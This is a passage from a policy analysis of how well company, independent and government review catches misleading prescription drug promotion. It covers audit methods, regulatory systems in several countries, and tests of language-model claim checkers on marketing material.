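| 99% | 50% | 99% |

Committees mostly send pieces back for changes, so the middle column is probably closer to real practice. But marketers also abandon ideas after a reviewer advises against them, sometimes before anyone has written a draft.

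The ceiling also depends on what counts as misleading. If all 27 of the unsettled journal advertisements were misleading too, the ceiling would fall from 50.6% to 18.1%. For the same set of 84 television commercials, the ceiling is 98% if only false claims count and 43% if potentially misleading ones count too.

Both formulas treat a piece as either caught or missed, so they ignore cases where a committee fixes only some of a piece's faults. Suppose every draft has five faults and the committee has an independent 87% chance of fixing each one. About half of the published pieces will still have a fault (1 − 0.87⁵), even though the committee removed 87% of all the faults. The faulty pieces will have 1.3 faults each on average. Korenstein and colleagues found an average of 1.37. Quite diligent committees could have produced that result, but so could committees that fixed nothing, if the drafts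 had few faults to begin with.

### How well judges agree

If experts disagree about whether an advertisement misleads, an audit's result depends partly on who judges. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In the study of journal advertisements, two judges gave the same rating 90.3% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 31% agreement, so kappa was (90.3 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 0.86. That is excellent agreement, but it comes from a random 5% of the advertisements, or about four of the 83.

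How much reviewers agree depends heavily on what they are asked to judge. Adams (2016), in *Fair Balance and Adequate Provision in Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Online Banner Advertisements*, studied 68 banner advertisements from April 2011 and had a second person judge 17 of them. The two agreed perfectly on whether an advertisement contained items such as a risk summary or a toll-free number. When they had to identify benefits and risks or decide whether an image was positive, kappa was between 0.55 and 0.61, which is moderate agreement at best, even with written instructions.

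Adams also shows that the choice of measure can reverse a judgment about whether advertisements are fair. The banners contained about seven risk facts for every benefit fact, so they were more than fair by a simple count. But almost 99% of the risk facts were in a scrolling box, while two-thirds of the benefit facts were in the main part of the advertisement. Many of the banners look much worse by the FDA's standard, which asks for comparable prominence.

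Most audits report little about agreement between judges. Only five of the 24 studies that Othman and colleagues reviewed gave any information on it. Almås and colleagues did not measure it, although two of their four judges took part in all three rounds. Faerber trained three people to classify the television claims and reported kappas above 0.70.

Training makes judges agree more often, but that doesn't show they are right, because three people who learn the same instructions will tend to make the same mistakes. A better test would be to have OPDP staff judge the same advertisements without knowing the researchers' verdicts. Othman and colleagues found no agreed definition of a misleading claim in the studies, so even two well-run audits may measure different things.

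### Is 49.4% too high?

Academic judges may be stricter than the FDA. Korenstein and colleagues tried to avoid this by reading the agency's 2008 letters first and then giving advertisements the benefit of the doubt. Some of their judgments resemble the FDA's. For example, their objection to the windsurfer is close to OPDP's 2025 objection to the gardening patient in the Turalio video.

Others are more doubtful. The judges faulted one advertisement for presenting a blood pressure drug as a first treatment for patients likely to need more than one drug, because treatment guidelines did not recommend the drug as a first or second choice. The FDA compares claims with the label, so it would have had no reason to object if the label allowed that use.

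None of the advertisements that drew FDA letters in 2008 was in the sample, but the agency reads so few of the pieces it receives that this is only weak evidence it would have accepted the 83 advertisements.

It also seems harsh to condemn a whole advertisement for one fault. The 41 failing advertisements had about 56 clear faults. The judges made 1,743 checks (83 advertisements times 21 items), so about 3% of checks found a clear fault. The true rate is somewhat higher, because many items did not apply to every advertisement. For example, only two advertisements contained quotations.

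Under the regulation, one misleading feature is enough to make an advertisement misleading, and a misleading headline can deceive a reader even if the other 20 items are in order. But checking so many items gives the judges many chances to be wrong. If they wrongly found a fault in 1% of checks, they would judge 19% of flawless advertisements misleading (1 − 0.99²¹), and the true share of misleading advertisements would be about 38% instead of 49.4%. Discussing each disagreement should have removed many such errors, and the researchers think they missed some subtle images, which would raise the true share.

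The age of the samples is a bigger problem, because none of these audits covers US promotion after July 2016. Since then the FDA has introduced its rule on presenting the major statement and sent far more letters, and companies have moved much of their promotion online. The Norwegian results show that promotion can improve a great deal in 20 years, though American companies work under different rules.

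Older US results don't show a clear trend either. A 1990 study of journal advertisements found that 92% failed to comply, but Korenstein and colleagues suggest that they may have found fewer because they were lenient. A fair guess is that outright falsehoods are now rare in prescription drug promotion in rich countries, while omissions and exaggeration remain common. This guess is least certain for social media and emails to doctors, which none of these audits sampled.

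### Compliant but uninformative

An advertisement can satisfy every item on the FDA's list and still be useless to a doctor. Korenstein and colleagues point out that an advertisement could comply fully while making no specific claim about effectiveness, giving no figures on risk and citing no verifiable references. They found many like this, including one for a new chemotherapy drug that gave the drug's approved use, called it the first in a new class, showed a vague image and listed safety information without numbers or references.

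In the whole sample, 58% of the advertisements gave no figures for serious risks, and 29% did not give suitable figures for benefits. Suitable figures were usually those that let a doctor work out how many patients must take the drug for one to benefit or, for cancer drugs, survival times. Klara and colleagues found that 26% of television commercials gave figures for benefits and none gave figures for risks.

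A cautious committee may let more misleading claims through. It can approve "Drug Q reduces the risk of another heart attack" more easily than a sentence that also gives the heart attack rates with and without the drug, because there is less to get wrong. The shorter claim is true and matches the label, but patients can't tell from it how small the benefit is.

Norwegian law goes further and requires information detailed enough for readers to form their own opinion of a drug's value. Almås and colleagues marked down phrases such as "a major step forward" as meaningless. Even so, they warn that a claim they rated correct may be untrue, because they compared it only with the source it cited. A recent mailing for a drug containing doxylamine and pyridoxine cited a favorable 2010 study. Other researchers reanalyzed the study's data in 2018 and found that the result depended heavily on the original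 method of handling missing data.

Public Citizen quotes a 2026 review in which R. L. Kravitz calls drug companies attentive to the letter of the law but "too often dismissive of the spirit". An auditor who measures only compliance would count the empty chemotherapy advertisement as a success.

### Logs, planted errors and FDA comments

To calculate a catch rate, researchers need drafts as well as published pieces. A company's rejection log would be a good start if it recorded each draft, the reviewers' objections and the outcome. Suppose a log shows that a committee stopped or corrected 300 of 1,000 drafts for being misleading. Independent judges then read the 700 it approved as written and find that 100 of them mislead. If the 300 objections were all sound and the corrections worked, the committee caught 300 of 400 misleading drafts, or 75%.

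The judges would also have to read the 300, because some of those drafts may have been fine, and counting them as catches would reward a committee that objects to everything. The same exercise would give the false alarm rate, the share of acceptable drafts that the committee flags.

Companies that use review software probably have most of this information already, but they have good reason to keep it private, since a list of misleading drafts would be useful to anyone suing them. The data that software vendors publish is much less informative. Vodori's figures on first-round approvals, for example, don't distinguish a piece rejected for a false claim from one rejected for a missing reference.

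Planted errors would give a cleaner answer. A company could take drafts that independent experts consider sound, insert a known fault into some, and send them through normal review. Some faults should be hard to catch, such as a missing warning or two true claims that mislead when placed side by side. With 100 altered drafts and a catch rate near 80%, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. The company would have to keep the altered drafts from reaching the public, and reviewers who knew about the test would probably read more carefully than usual.

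No company appears to have published either kind of data. The FDA may hold a partial substitute, because companies sometimes ask it to comment on launch materials that their own committees have already seen. If the agency published how often it objected to those drafts, and on what grounds, outsiders could estimate how much material that the FDA considers misleading gets past company reviewers. The estimate would cover only the drafts companies chose to send, which may be the ones they are least sure about.

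## Company, independent and government pre-approval compared

US drug companies approve their own promotion. In Canada, an outside body approves material for health professionals, and in Australia, industry associations approved some medicine advertisements until 2020. The UK and Sweden leave approval to the company and let industry bodies rule on complaints. These systems cover different products and audiences, so comparisons between them are rough, but they offer some evidence on whether it helps to have an outsider approve each piece, check for breaches afterwards, or set heavier penalties.

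| Arrangement | Who approves before use | What outsiders receive | Who pays | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | A named company signatory | What the industry authority asks for, and some launch material for the government regulator | Drug companies, through levies and charges | A charge, publicity, an audit or suspension from the trade association |
| Sweden | The company | Copies of print material, mailings, internet advertisements and films | Drug companies, through charges and their trade association | A charge and a published ruling |
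| Canada | An independent board | Material for health professionals, before use | The company, by fee | A complaint to the board, or government action |
| Australia until June 2020 | An industry association acting for the regulator | Medicine advertisements in print, broadcast and outdoor media | The advertiser, by fee | A warning, a fine or a court case |
| Australia since July 2020 | The advertiser, except for references to serious disease | Applications to mention serious disease | The advertiser | A warning, a fine or a court case |
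| United States | The company | A copy of each piece at first use, and a few pieces earlier | The company, for its own review | An FDA letter, seizure, an injunction or prosecution |

### A signatory in the UK, a monitor in Sweden

Under the UK industry's Code of Practice, a named signatory, normally a doctor or pharmacist, must certify the final version of a promotional piece before the company uses it. The signatory declares that the piece follows the code and the law and presents the facts fairly. The company must give regulators the signatory's name in advance. One identifiable professional is therefore responsible for each piece, but that person acts for the company, and usually nobody outside the company has to see the piece before it is used.

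If someone complains in the UK, an authority set up by the trade association, the ABPI, decides whether the company broke the code. In Sweden, a doctor appointed by its own trade association decides. Both countries have an appeal body on which industry representatives hold about half the seats. A company that objects to a competitor's promotion must first try to settle the matter privately, and private settlements leave no public record. If the company complains and loses, it pays the charge itself.

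Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015), in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, counted the rulings from 2004 to 2012. The UK bodies found 597 cases in breach and the Swedish bodies 536, more than one a week in each country. Misleading information, claims and comparisons were the most common type of breach in both countries. In one UK case, Takeda had advertised "no long-term cardio-vascular concerns" with its diabetes drug Actos without mentioning that the drug could cause or worsen heart failure.

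These counts show that certification regularly let through misleading claims, including serious ones. The UK bodies treated 100 of the 597 cases as particularly serious, and the Swedish bodies 101 of the 536. The counts don't show how often certified material misleads, because nobody knows how many pieces UK companies used, and some breaches concerned hospitality or the conduct of sales representatives.

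The two countries found their cases differently. Swedish companies had to send copies of most printed and online promotion to the examiner, who checked them for breaches. This monitoring produced 430 complaints, or 47% of the Swedish total. The UK authority was also supposed to monitor promotion, but in nine years its monitoring produced only two complaints, or 0.2% of the UK total. It reported settling another 25 matters informally from 2006 to 2012, none in the last three of those years.

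Health professionals made 40% of the complaints in the UK, compared with 7% in Sweden. The UK authority normally keeps individual complainants' names confidential, which may be why it received 45 complaints from current or former industry employees and Sweden received none.

The UK has more than six times Sweden's population, yet the two systems found similar numbers of breaches. It seems more likely that many UK breaches went unreported than that UK companies behaved better. The Swedish figures also include nonprescription drugs, which the UK figures leave out.

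Swedish companies submitted 4,693 pieces in 2004 and 2,715 in 2012. If the number fell steadily, they submitted about 33,000 over the period, and the examiner opened a case for roughly one in 80. The FDA sent one letter for every 30,000 pieces in 2024. A Swedish company therefore had far more reason to expect that someone would read its brochure and object, but the standards and sanctions differ too much to say that Swedish promotion was worse.

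The falling numbers also don't clearly show that behavior improved. Swedish rulings against companies fell by 23% from 2004 to 2012, but submissions fell by 41%, so rulings per submission rose by about 30%. Serious violations became rarer in both countries toward the end of the period, but in 2013 they rose from one to nine in Sweden and from eight to 15 in the UK.

### What a breach costs

From 2009 to 2012, charges across the whole UK industry averaged €765,000 a year, about 0.0051% of UK drug sales. Charges across the whole Swedish industry averaged €447,000 a year, about 0.014% of Swedish sales. At those rates, a company with sales of €100 million would pay €5,100 a year in the UK or €14,000 in Sweden. The same company would spend about €9 million a year on promotion if it matched the share of sales that US drug companies spent in 2010.

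The charges fund the complaints system and are not meant as punishment. The UK authority regards publicity as its main sanction. It can also refer a company for an audit or a public reprimand. In March 2023 the ABPI suspended Novo Nordisk for two years over weight-management courses that promoted its drug Saxenda without making the company's role clear. Swedish bodies can order a company to publish a correction, but Zetterqvist and colleagues found that they had never done so.

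Bayer continued to claim that its erection drug Levitra worked rapidly, in terms that did not match the approved product information, despite three successive Swedish rulings against it. Seven companies each committed more than ten serious violations across the two countries, and all seven were among the world's 17 largest drug companies by sales. Large companies promote more products, so this doesn't prove that they were less careful than small ones, but they could afford a competent review committee.

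### Antidepressant advertisements in Sweden

The number of rulings can also understate how much misleading material readers see. *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden* (Zetterqvist and Mulinari, 2013) matched every antidepressant advertisement in the country's main medical journal from 1994 to 2003 to the industry's rulings. There were only 23 rulings against companies, but the same claims often appeared in several advertisements, and each advertisement usually ran many times. In all, 247 of the 722 printed advertisements (34%) broke the code by the industry's own standards.

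The median time from first printing to a ruling was 15 weeks, and in a quarter of cases it was 47 weeks or more. By then, a typical campaign had run seven advertisements. Rulings came significantly sooner when the examiner started the case himself than when he waited for a complaint. This is unsurprising, because he read the journal as it came out, whereas a competitor had to notice the claim, argue with the company and then decide to complain.

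Companies usually stopped using a claim within two or three weeks of losing a case over it. In three of the 23 cases they kept using the claim, once for 88 weeks, and the industry bodies took no further action.

Monitoring also missed many exaggerated claims about effectiveness. Sixteen advertisements, printed 136 times in total, claimed that at least 75% of patients responded to a drug. One said that "9 of 10 people with depression are cured" and defined a cure as a halving of the symptom score. In the trials that companies had submitted to the Swedish regulator, an average of 48% of patients responded to an antidepressant and 32% to placebo. The examiner never objected to these claims, although he and the appeal committee ruled against more than half of the advertisements that compared one antidepressant with another.

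Zetterqvist and Mulinari consider the general claims a breach of the code, because each relied on a favorable study when the evidence as a whole was much weaker. The code forbade companies to cite studies misleadingly, so a reference alone was not enough to justify a claim, and the examiner had applied that rule to other drugs. Competitors had less reason to complain about a claim that made all antidepressants look good, so the examiner may have been the only person in the system likely to challenge it.

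Fines for these advertisements totaled about €108,000 over ten years in which antidepressant sales were about €1.2 billion. The fines added 11% to what companies had paid for the advertising space. The standard fine later rose from €1,100 to between €4,500 and €15,800, depending on the offense, but the number of rulings against companies did not fall. This is weak evidence against penalties in general, because even the higher fines were tiny compared with sales.

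### Canada's independent reviewer

In Canada, the Pharmaceutical Advertising Advisory Board (PAAB), a nonprofit, reviews promotion to health professionals before companies use it. Its preclearance service is the only one for this material that Health Canada, the government regulator, recognizes.

A company or its advertising agency submits the piece through an online system and pays a fee. A PAAB reviewer checks it against a code covering evidence, fair balance and the approved product information, and the two sides can discuss particular points inside the document. An approved piece carries PAAB's logo, and the approval expires unless the company renews it. For a new drug, PAAB will review up to two pieces while Health Canada finishes its assessment, but it withholds approval until the drug is on the market's list of approved drugs. PAAB gives only advisory comments on consumer advertisements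 for prescription drugs.

PAAB completed over 7,700 reviews in 2016. It had 14 reviewers at about that time, so each handled around 550 a year, or two to three every working day. Since 2022 companies have been able to pay for faster service, which PAAB says is just as rigorous. PAAB also planned to introduce an AI model for regulatory review in stages during 2025.

PAAB depends on fees from the companies it reviews, which could tempt it to be lenient. The temptation is weaker than it would be if recognized reviewers competed for customers, because a company that dislikes PAAB's decision can't take the piece to another reviewer. PAAB's board is less detached from the industry than the word "independent" suggests. Of the 12 organizations represented, four are associations of product makers, and two represent medical publishers and advertising agencies. The others represent doctors, dentists,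 nurse practitioners, pharmacists, patients and consumers. Health Canada may send an observer and keeps all its legal powers over advertising.

PAAB's board commissioned an independent audit in 2015, but it covered operations and consistency between reviews, not whether approved advertisements mislead doctors. Reviewers who apply the code consistently can still miss a misleading picture every time.

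PAAB is unusually well placed to measure its catch rate and false alarm rate because it receives companies' drafts, objects to some of them and sees the final versions. It could have outside experts judge a sample and then publish both rates.

### Australia ends pre-approval

Australia bans advertising prescription drugs to the public, so its pre-approval system covered products such as painkillers, vitamins and herbal remedies. Two industry associations approved advertisements on behalf of the government regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA). They reviewed more than 2,000 a year and took seven days on average (Harvey, 2018, *Scrapping pre-approval of medicine ads will put consumers at risk*).

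The associations seldom had time to examine the evidence behind a claim in detail. They apparently approved advertisements for Nurofen's "specific pain" products, although the versions for migraine, back pain and other complaints all contained the same ingredient. The system also did not cover the internet, pay television or leaflets, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *regulatory reform to the advertising of medicines and medical devices* (2016).

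Even this limited check changed many advertisements. ASMI, one of the associations, estimated that 60% to 70% of the advertisements it received needed amendment, in evidence that the Australian Greens quoted when they opposed abolition in the Senate. The companies had presumably thought these advertisements were ready, or nearly ready, to publish. The estimate includes small corrections, so it doesn't measure how many drafts were misleading. ASMI was also defending a service it ran.

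ASMI, by then renamed CHP Australia, reported in a 2020 seminar, *Advertising Obligations & Liabilities*, that only 5% to 9% of the complaints upheld by the national complaints panel concerned pre-approved advertisements. What this shows about pre-approval depends on the share of all advertisements that were pre-approved, which CHP Australia did not give. If 7% of advertisements were pre-approved and they accounted for 7% of upheld complaints, they did no better than the rest. If half were pre-approved and they accounted for the same 7%, they were about 13 times less likely than the rest to draw an upheld complaint. CHP Australia was also about to launch AdCheck, a voluntary paid service to replace compulsory pre-approval.

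A government-commissioned expert review had recommended ending pre-approval in favor of more self-regulation. The reviewers also warned that more advertisers might break the rules unless the regulator gained stronger powers (Grove and Power, 2017, *Therapeutic Goods Amendment (2017 Measures No. 1) Bill 2017*). Parliament increased the penalties in 2018 but kept pre-approval for two more years, as Painaustralia reported. Pre-approval ended on July 1, 2020, for advertisements on television, radio, billboards and other media the TGA had specified.

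### Why the Australian figures can't settle it

TGA (2020) and TGA's *Therapeutic Goods Advertising Compliance Annual Report 2020-21* (2021) give figures for the years before and after the change. Australian reporting years run from July to June.

| Year | Pre-approval | Complaints or reports received | Cases opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | Yes | 1,468 | 2,436 |
| 2019–20 | Yes | 2,227 | 3,047 |
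| 2020–21 | No | 2,074 | 1,140 |

In the table, reports fell by 7% and cases by 63% after the check ended. Most of the fall in cases came from a change in how the TGA handled complaints, so it is weak evidence that advertising improved. Until the end of October 2020, the TGA assessed every complaint and opened a case for each advertiser involved. From November, it concentrated on published priorities, such as COVID-19 products and medicinal cannabis, and could record other reports for information only.

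The TGA opened 830 cases in the first four months without pre-approval, or about 208 a month, compared with 254 a month the year before. In the next eight months it opened 310, or about 39 a month. Advertisers' behaviour is unlikely to have improved suddenly enough in November to explain this drop.

The pandemic distorted the figures for both years. About a quarter of the cases in 2019–20 (774 of 3,047) concerned COVID-19, and nearly all of those came after February. Companies that had never sold medical products started advertising hand sanitizer, masks and test kits. Some of these advertisements were dangerous or dishonest, but they provide little evidence of whether vitamin companies behaved worse once their television commercials no longer needed approval.

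Most of the TGA's work also concerned promotion that pre-approval would not have caught. In priority cases closed from November 2020, about 84% of the products were not on the national register of medical products. Their sellers were generally not allowed to advertise them and were unlikely to submit the advertisements for approval.

Even the earlier years are a poor baseline. Until June 2018, complaints went to an independent panel with members from medicine, pharmacy, industry and consumer groups, as *Complementary medicines advertising policy Part I* describes. The TGA then took over, and a new advertising code followed in January 2019. Sinclair (2020), in *Review of the Therapeutic Goods Advertising Framework*, judged that these reforms were moving in the right direction, but she reported in June 2020, before pre-approval ended.

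Harvey had suggested a better test of whether the new penalties and education were working. If they were, the share of submitted advertisements needing revision should have fallen. Australia could have kept pre-approval until that happened. By ending it on a fixed date, the government also gave up the best measure of whether it was still needed. Researchers could still have judges who don't know the dates rate television and print advertisements from before and after July 2020.

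The TGA kept one form of pre-approval, which advertisers need before they can refer to a serious disease in consumer advertising. In 2020–21 the TGA received 42 applications, approved 20 and refused two, while companies withdrew 27. These outcomes add up to more than 42, so some must have concerned applications from the previous year. Some companies withdrew because the TGA had issued a general permission that covered their product. For instance, all sellers of registered low-dose aspirin were allowed to use references to serious disease that matched the medicine's approved uses, without applying individually.

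This focuses reviewers on the claims most likely to hurt someone, but only if advertisers ask for permission. Mentioning serious diseases without permission was one of the main reasons the TGA fined companies that year.

### FDA review before use

The FDA can't routinely require advance approval of advertisements, but it sees some promotion early in three ways, none quite like Canadian preclearance.

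**Voluntary comments.** A company launching a drug can ask the FDA to comment on the core material, which contains the campaign's main messages. The FDA completed 13 of these reviews from October 2023 to March 2024, while it receives roughly 150,000 promotional pieces a year. The reviews may still influence many later pieces, because a company will repeat the same messages throughout a launch. The FDA aims to answer within 45 days, but this excludes time spent consulting other parts of the agency, so companies can wait longer.

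**Accelerated approval.** The FDA sometimes approves a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as tumor shrinkage, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Under 21 CFR 314.550, the company must submit the promotional material it plans to use in the first 120 days after approval while the FDA is still reviewing the drug. It must normally submit later material at least 30 days before using it. The company doesn't have to wait for a favorable answer, but ignoring an objection would be risky, since the FDA can withdraw an accelerated approval over misleading promotion.

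In 2007 Congress allowed the FDA to require companies to submit television advertisements up to 45 days before broadcast. The agency can recommend changes but generally can't order them. However, it can require a specific warning if the advertisement would be false or misleading without it, and it can require the advertisement to state when the FDA approved the drug. In a 2012 draft, the FDA proposed using this power for selected advertisements, including the first for a new drug and those for drugs with especially serious risks.

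A company can therefore get the FDA's opinion on a campaign before using it. This gives the FDA a chance to prevent a bad campaign, but the company doesn't need its permission to publish. Focusing on accelerated-approval drugs makes sense because their benefits are less certain and doctors have little experience with them.

British regulators have also reviewed some launch advertising in advance since 2005, after a parliamentary committee criticized the industry's influence. They reviewed material for 40 products in 2012 and said the reviews raised standards, but planned to cut back to a few important pieces. Zetterqvist and colleagues thought more vetting was needed because of the number of misleading claims. Sweden's constitution prohibits censorship and would probably stop the government from vetting advertisements at all.

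### Independence, monitoring or penalties?

Monitoring has the best evidence, at least for finding misleading promotion. It started nearly half of Sweden's cases, including 44% of the serious ones, and led to faster rulings on antidepressants than complaints did. A competitor or doctor might have complained about some of those cases if the examiner had not, but no complaint about the inflated response rates succeeded.

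There is much less evidence that monitoring deters companies. Swedish drug makers knew that someone was checking their advertisements, but a third of those for antidepressants still broke the code, and the penalties for being caught were very small.

The case for independent approval rests mainly on ASMI's estimate that most advertisements needed changes. Even if half of those changes were trivial, an outsider was still correcting about a third of the advertisements that companies wanted to run. This is a good reason not to rely on company approval alone, particularly for vitamins and herbal products, whose makers may have weaker review than large drug companies. We can't tell from this estimate whether the approved versions were accurate, and nobody has compared them with similar advertisements that skipped the process.

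The most encouraging sign is that mailings to Norwegian family doctors, which companies must now send to the regulator first, have improved. Stronger enforcement and a drop in the number of mailings may explain some of the improvement.

Large penalties remain mostly untested as a deterrent. In the US, recoveries from whistleblower lawsuits against drug companies came to about 0.8% of prescription drug sales from 2009 to 2012, more than 150 times the UK rate, but those cases involved fraud against the government, not just misleading advertisements. Australian courts can now impose penalties of millions of dollars, and one ordered a supplement seller to pay A$11 million in 2021. The TGA also rechecked 391 closed cases in 2020–21 and found that 95% of the advertisers were still complying. This suggests that companies usually comply once a regulator has contacted them, but most of these advertisers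 had faced much milder action than a court penalty. Testing whether the threat of large penalties deters other companies would require a country to raise them without changing the rest of its system, and Australia changed nearly everything within about two years.

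## How automated claim checking works and where it fails

The FDA receives far more drug promotion than its staff can read, so software may be the only way to check it all. A claim checker is a program that compares a statement with evidence or rules and returns a verdict. People in the drug industry already use AI to review drafts, and the FDA says it uses AI to monitor advertisements. In tests on marketing material, the better claim checkers missed a quarter or more of the violations. None of the tests below compared a program with a company's review committee on the same drug promotion.

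### From a brochure to a verdict

Suppose a brochure for Drug Q, the invented blood pressure pill, reads: "Drug Q cuts heart attacks by 25%. It's one pill a day. Feel like yourself again." A typical claim checker would process it in five steps:

1. Split. A language model breaks the text into single claims that make sense on their own, so "It's one pill a day" becomes "Drug Q is one pill a day".
2. Select. The model picks out the claims worth checking. "Feel like yourself again" looks like a slogan, so it probably drops out here.
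3. Retrieve. A search program finds passages about each remaining claim in the label, the cited trial or another source. For the 25% claim, it returns the label's account of the trial, in which 3% of patients taking Drug Q had another heart attack, compared with 4% taking placebo.
4. Judge. A model compares each claim with the passage and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "not enough information". A fall from 4% to 3% is a 25% reduction, so the verdict is "supported".
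5. Combine. The program turns the separate verdicts into one for the whole brochure. It might fail the brochure for a single contradicted claim, or it might report the share of claims that have support. The share can be deceptive, because a brochure with 19 correct claims and one wrong maximum dose would score 95%.

Every step can introduce errors. Splitting the text can separate a claim from the words that give it its meaning. Hassani, Sabetzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Legal Compliance Automation*, give the example of a contract sentence that begins "These measures include" and doesn't say what the measures protect. In their early tests on data protection contracts, checking whole paragraphs instead of single sentences raised accuracy by as much as 40%.

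The selection step can discard a slogan that the FDA would object to. If the search misses a passage that contradicts a claim, the judging model can't take it into account. The judging model can also be too literal. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 rejected claims for any rounding of a number until the researchers changed its instructions.

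### Why the 25% headline passes

The Drug Q brochure passes because both of its checkable claims have support. But it doesn't mention how small the risk was to begin with, that the trial covered only people who had already had a heart attack, or that patients need monthly liver tests.

A stricter judging model might return "not enough information" for the headline, because the label supports it only for people with a previous heart attack. The omission of the starting risk is harder to catch, because the arithmetic is right without it. The omission of the liver tests is harder still, because the brochure makes no claim about them for the program to check.

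The position paper *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that better logic wouldn't solve this problem. It calls a statement misleading if it is factually correct but conveys something false or unsupported, including whatever readers would typically infer. In one example, a couple, John and Marilyn, have a fight and break up. If John had already decided to leave before the fight, a sentence that suggests otherwise is misleading even though it fits the facts. Some fact-checking programs use formal logic to test whether a claim follows from the evidence. The 25% claim follows from the label, so it would pass that test too.

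A developer could add a step in which a model lists what readers are likely to infer and then checks each inference. The inference that 25 of every 100 people who take Drug Q avoid a heart attack would fail, because the label's figures give one in 100. Deciding which inferences to include is hard. A short list will miss some common misunderstandings, but nearly all advertising would fail if the list included every conceivable one. The FDA's standard is what a reasonable consumer would take from the piece, so someone would have to test the list with real readers.

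### Sources and rules

So far the program has checked whether a source supports what the brochure says. It can also check whether the brochure follows the rules, which may require something the brochure leaves out. To do this, it finds the rules that apply and tests the whole brochure against each one.

The FDA recommends showing both underlying rates beside a relative reduction, with equal prominence. A program can turn this into three questions: does the brochure give a relative reduction, do both rates appear next to it, and are they equally prominent? The 25% headline fails on the second question. Another rule, requiring any brochure that promotes Drug Q to mention the liver tests, would catch the missing warning.

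*Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this process for pictures. A language model breaks a written rule into small statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". Other programs find the objects and words in the picture, work out their positions and determine which statements are true. If the verdict is wrong, a reviewer can find the statement that caused the mistake, which is harder with a model that returns only "compliant".

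A rule can catch an omission only if someone foresaw it, and a requirement such as comparable prominence is hard to turn into a yes-or-no test. A rule check also can't confirm that 3% and 4% are the right figures. A checker for drug promotion must therefore both apply rules and compare claims with their sources.

*Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion* (2024), an early proposal for AI models that answer questions about medical products, concentrated on detecting unapproved uses. The program put the user's question and the model's answer into a standard form, identified the product and condition they named, and flagged the product if it wasn't approved for that condition. This could catch a claim that Anktiva treats all cancers, but not an exaggerated claim about the cancer it is approved to treat.

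### A test on bank marketing

In January 2026, Purpura, Chen and Shinde published one of the more detailed tests of a marketing checker, in *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content*. They work at the bank Capital One and tested the checker on bank marketing. One sample requirement is that a bank waiving an account fee for a promotional period must state when the fee starts, much like requiring a drug company to mention a risk.

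In the first stage, a search program ranks 460 requirements by how closely they match a draft marketing email and keeps the top 50. In the test, those 50 included 89% of the relevant requirements. In the second stage, a small language model reads the whole draft alongside one requirement at a time, writes out its reasoning and answers whether the draft violates that requirement.

The researchers tested the second stage on 4,324 pairs of a draft and a requirement, half of which contained a violation. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 with one billion (1B) or three billion (3B) parameters, rewarding some for correct verdicts and others for explanations worded like reference explanations. The false alarm rates below follow from the reported precision, which is the share of a checker's flags that are right.

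| Model | What training rewarded | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wording of the explanation | 92% | 92% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Correct verdicts | 43% | 34% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Both | 74% | 52% | 61% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Wording of the explanation | 74% | 41% | 67% |

The model in the top row caught the most violations, but only because it flagged almost everything. The best model overall caught 74% of violations but flagged about two in five acceptable pairs. The second stage can only check requirements that the search finds, so if the two stages make mistakes independently, the whole checker would catch about 66% of violations (0.89 × 0.74).

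Oddly, rewarding the wording of explanations worked better than rewarding correct verdicts. Purpura and colleagues suspect that a written explanation gives the model more to learn from than a single "true" or "false". But a plausible explanation can be wrong even when the verdict is right. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025), which tested models on undisclosed advertising by influencers, warns that a model can label a post correctly while citing irrelevant or invented legal provisions.

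Another weakness of the bank test is that no lawyer labeled the examples. A larger Llama model wrote violations into the drafts, explained them and confirmed their presence, and the researchers kept only the confirmed ones. The catch rate therefore measures agreement with the larger model, and the test excludes any violation that model couldn't recognize. On the other hand, the checker's three billion parameters are tiny by current standards, and the researchers expected larger models to benefit more from their training. They designed the checker for use under human supervision and did not compare it with human reviewers.

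They also counted any answer their software couldn't interpret as "no violation". For the best model, about 5% of answers were not in the correct format. A real system should send those answers to a person, or a technical fault will count as an approval.

### Health products and advertising images

*EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how well three experts and a range of AI models could identify which rules, if any, an advertisement broke. The test material was 2,833 texts and 13,961 images from Chinese online shops, advertising products for purposes such as weight loss and height growth. Sellers had disguised many of the prohibited claims.

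The experts gave exactly the right set of answers for 57% of the texts and 51% of the images. The best models scored 32% and 27%. When one correct answer was enough, the experts scored 69% on both, while the best models scored 55% on texts and 59% on images.

This comparison is unfair to the models. The researchers removed every item on which all their screening models gave the same answer, because they considered those items too easy, but they didn't remove items that people found easy. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence of how today's best models would compare. It is more surprising that the experts missed the reference answers as often as they did, since experts in advertising law also wrote those answers. Neither score gives a catch rate or a false alarm rate.

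Kim and colleagues tested still images against the UK's advertising code. When they gave the model Gemma 4 only the rules and a picture, it caught 57.5% of violations, and about 57% of its flags were right. With their method, it caught 69.8%, and about 81% of its flags were right. A competing method caught 73.4%, but more than half of its flags were wrong. The share of flags that were right can be calculated from the published scores, but the false alarm rate can't, because it also depends on how many compliant cases the test contained.

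The same trade-off appeared in influencer advertising. Google's gemini-2.5-flash-lite was better at finding hidden advertisements, and OpenAI's gpt-5-nano raised fewer false alarms. A company would have to decide whether missing a violation is worse than wasting a reviewer's time. That depends on the claim, because missing a fatal side effect is much worse than blocking a harmless adjective.

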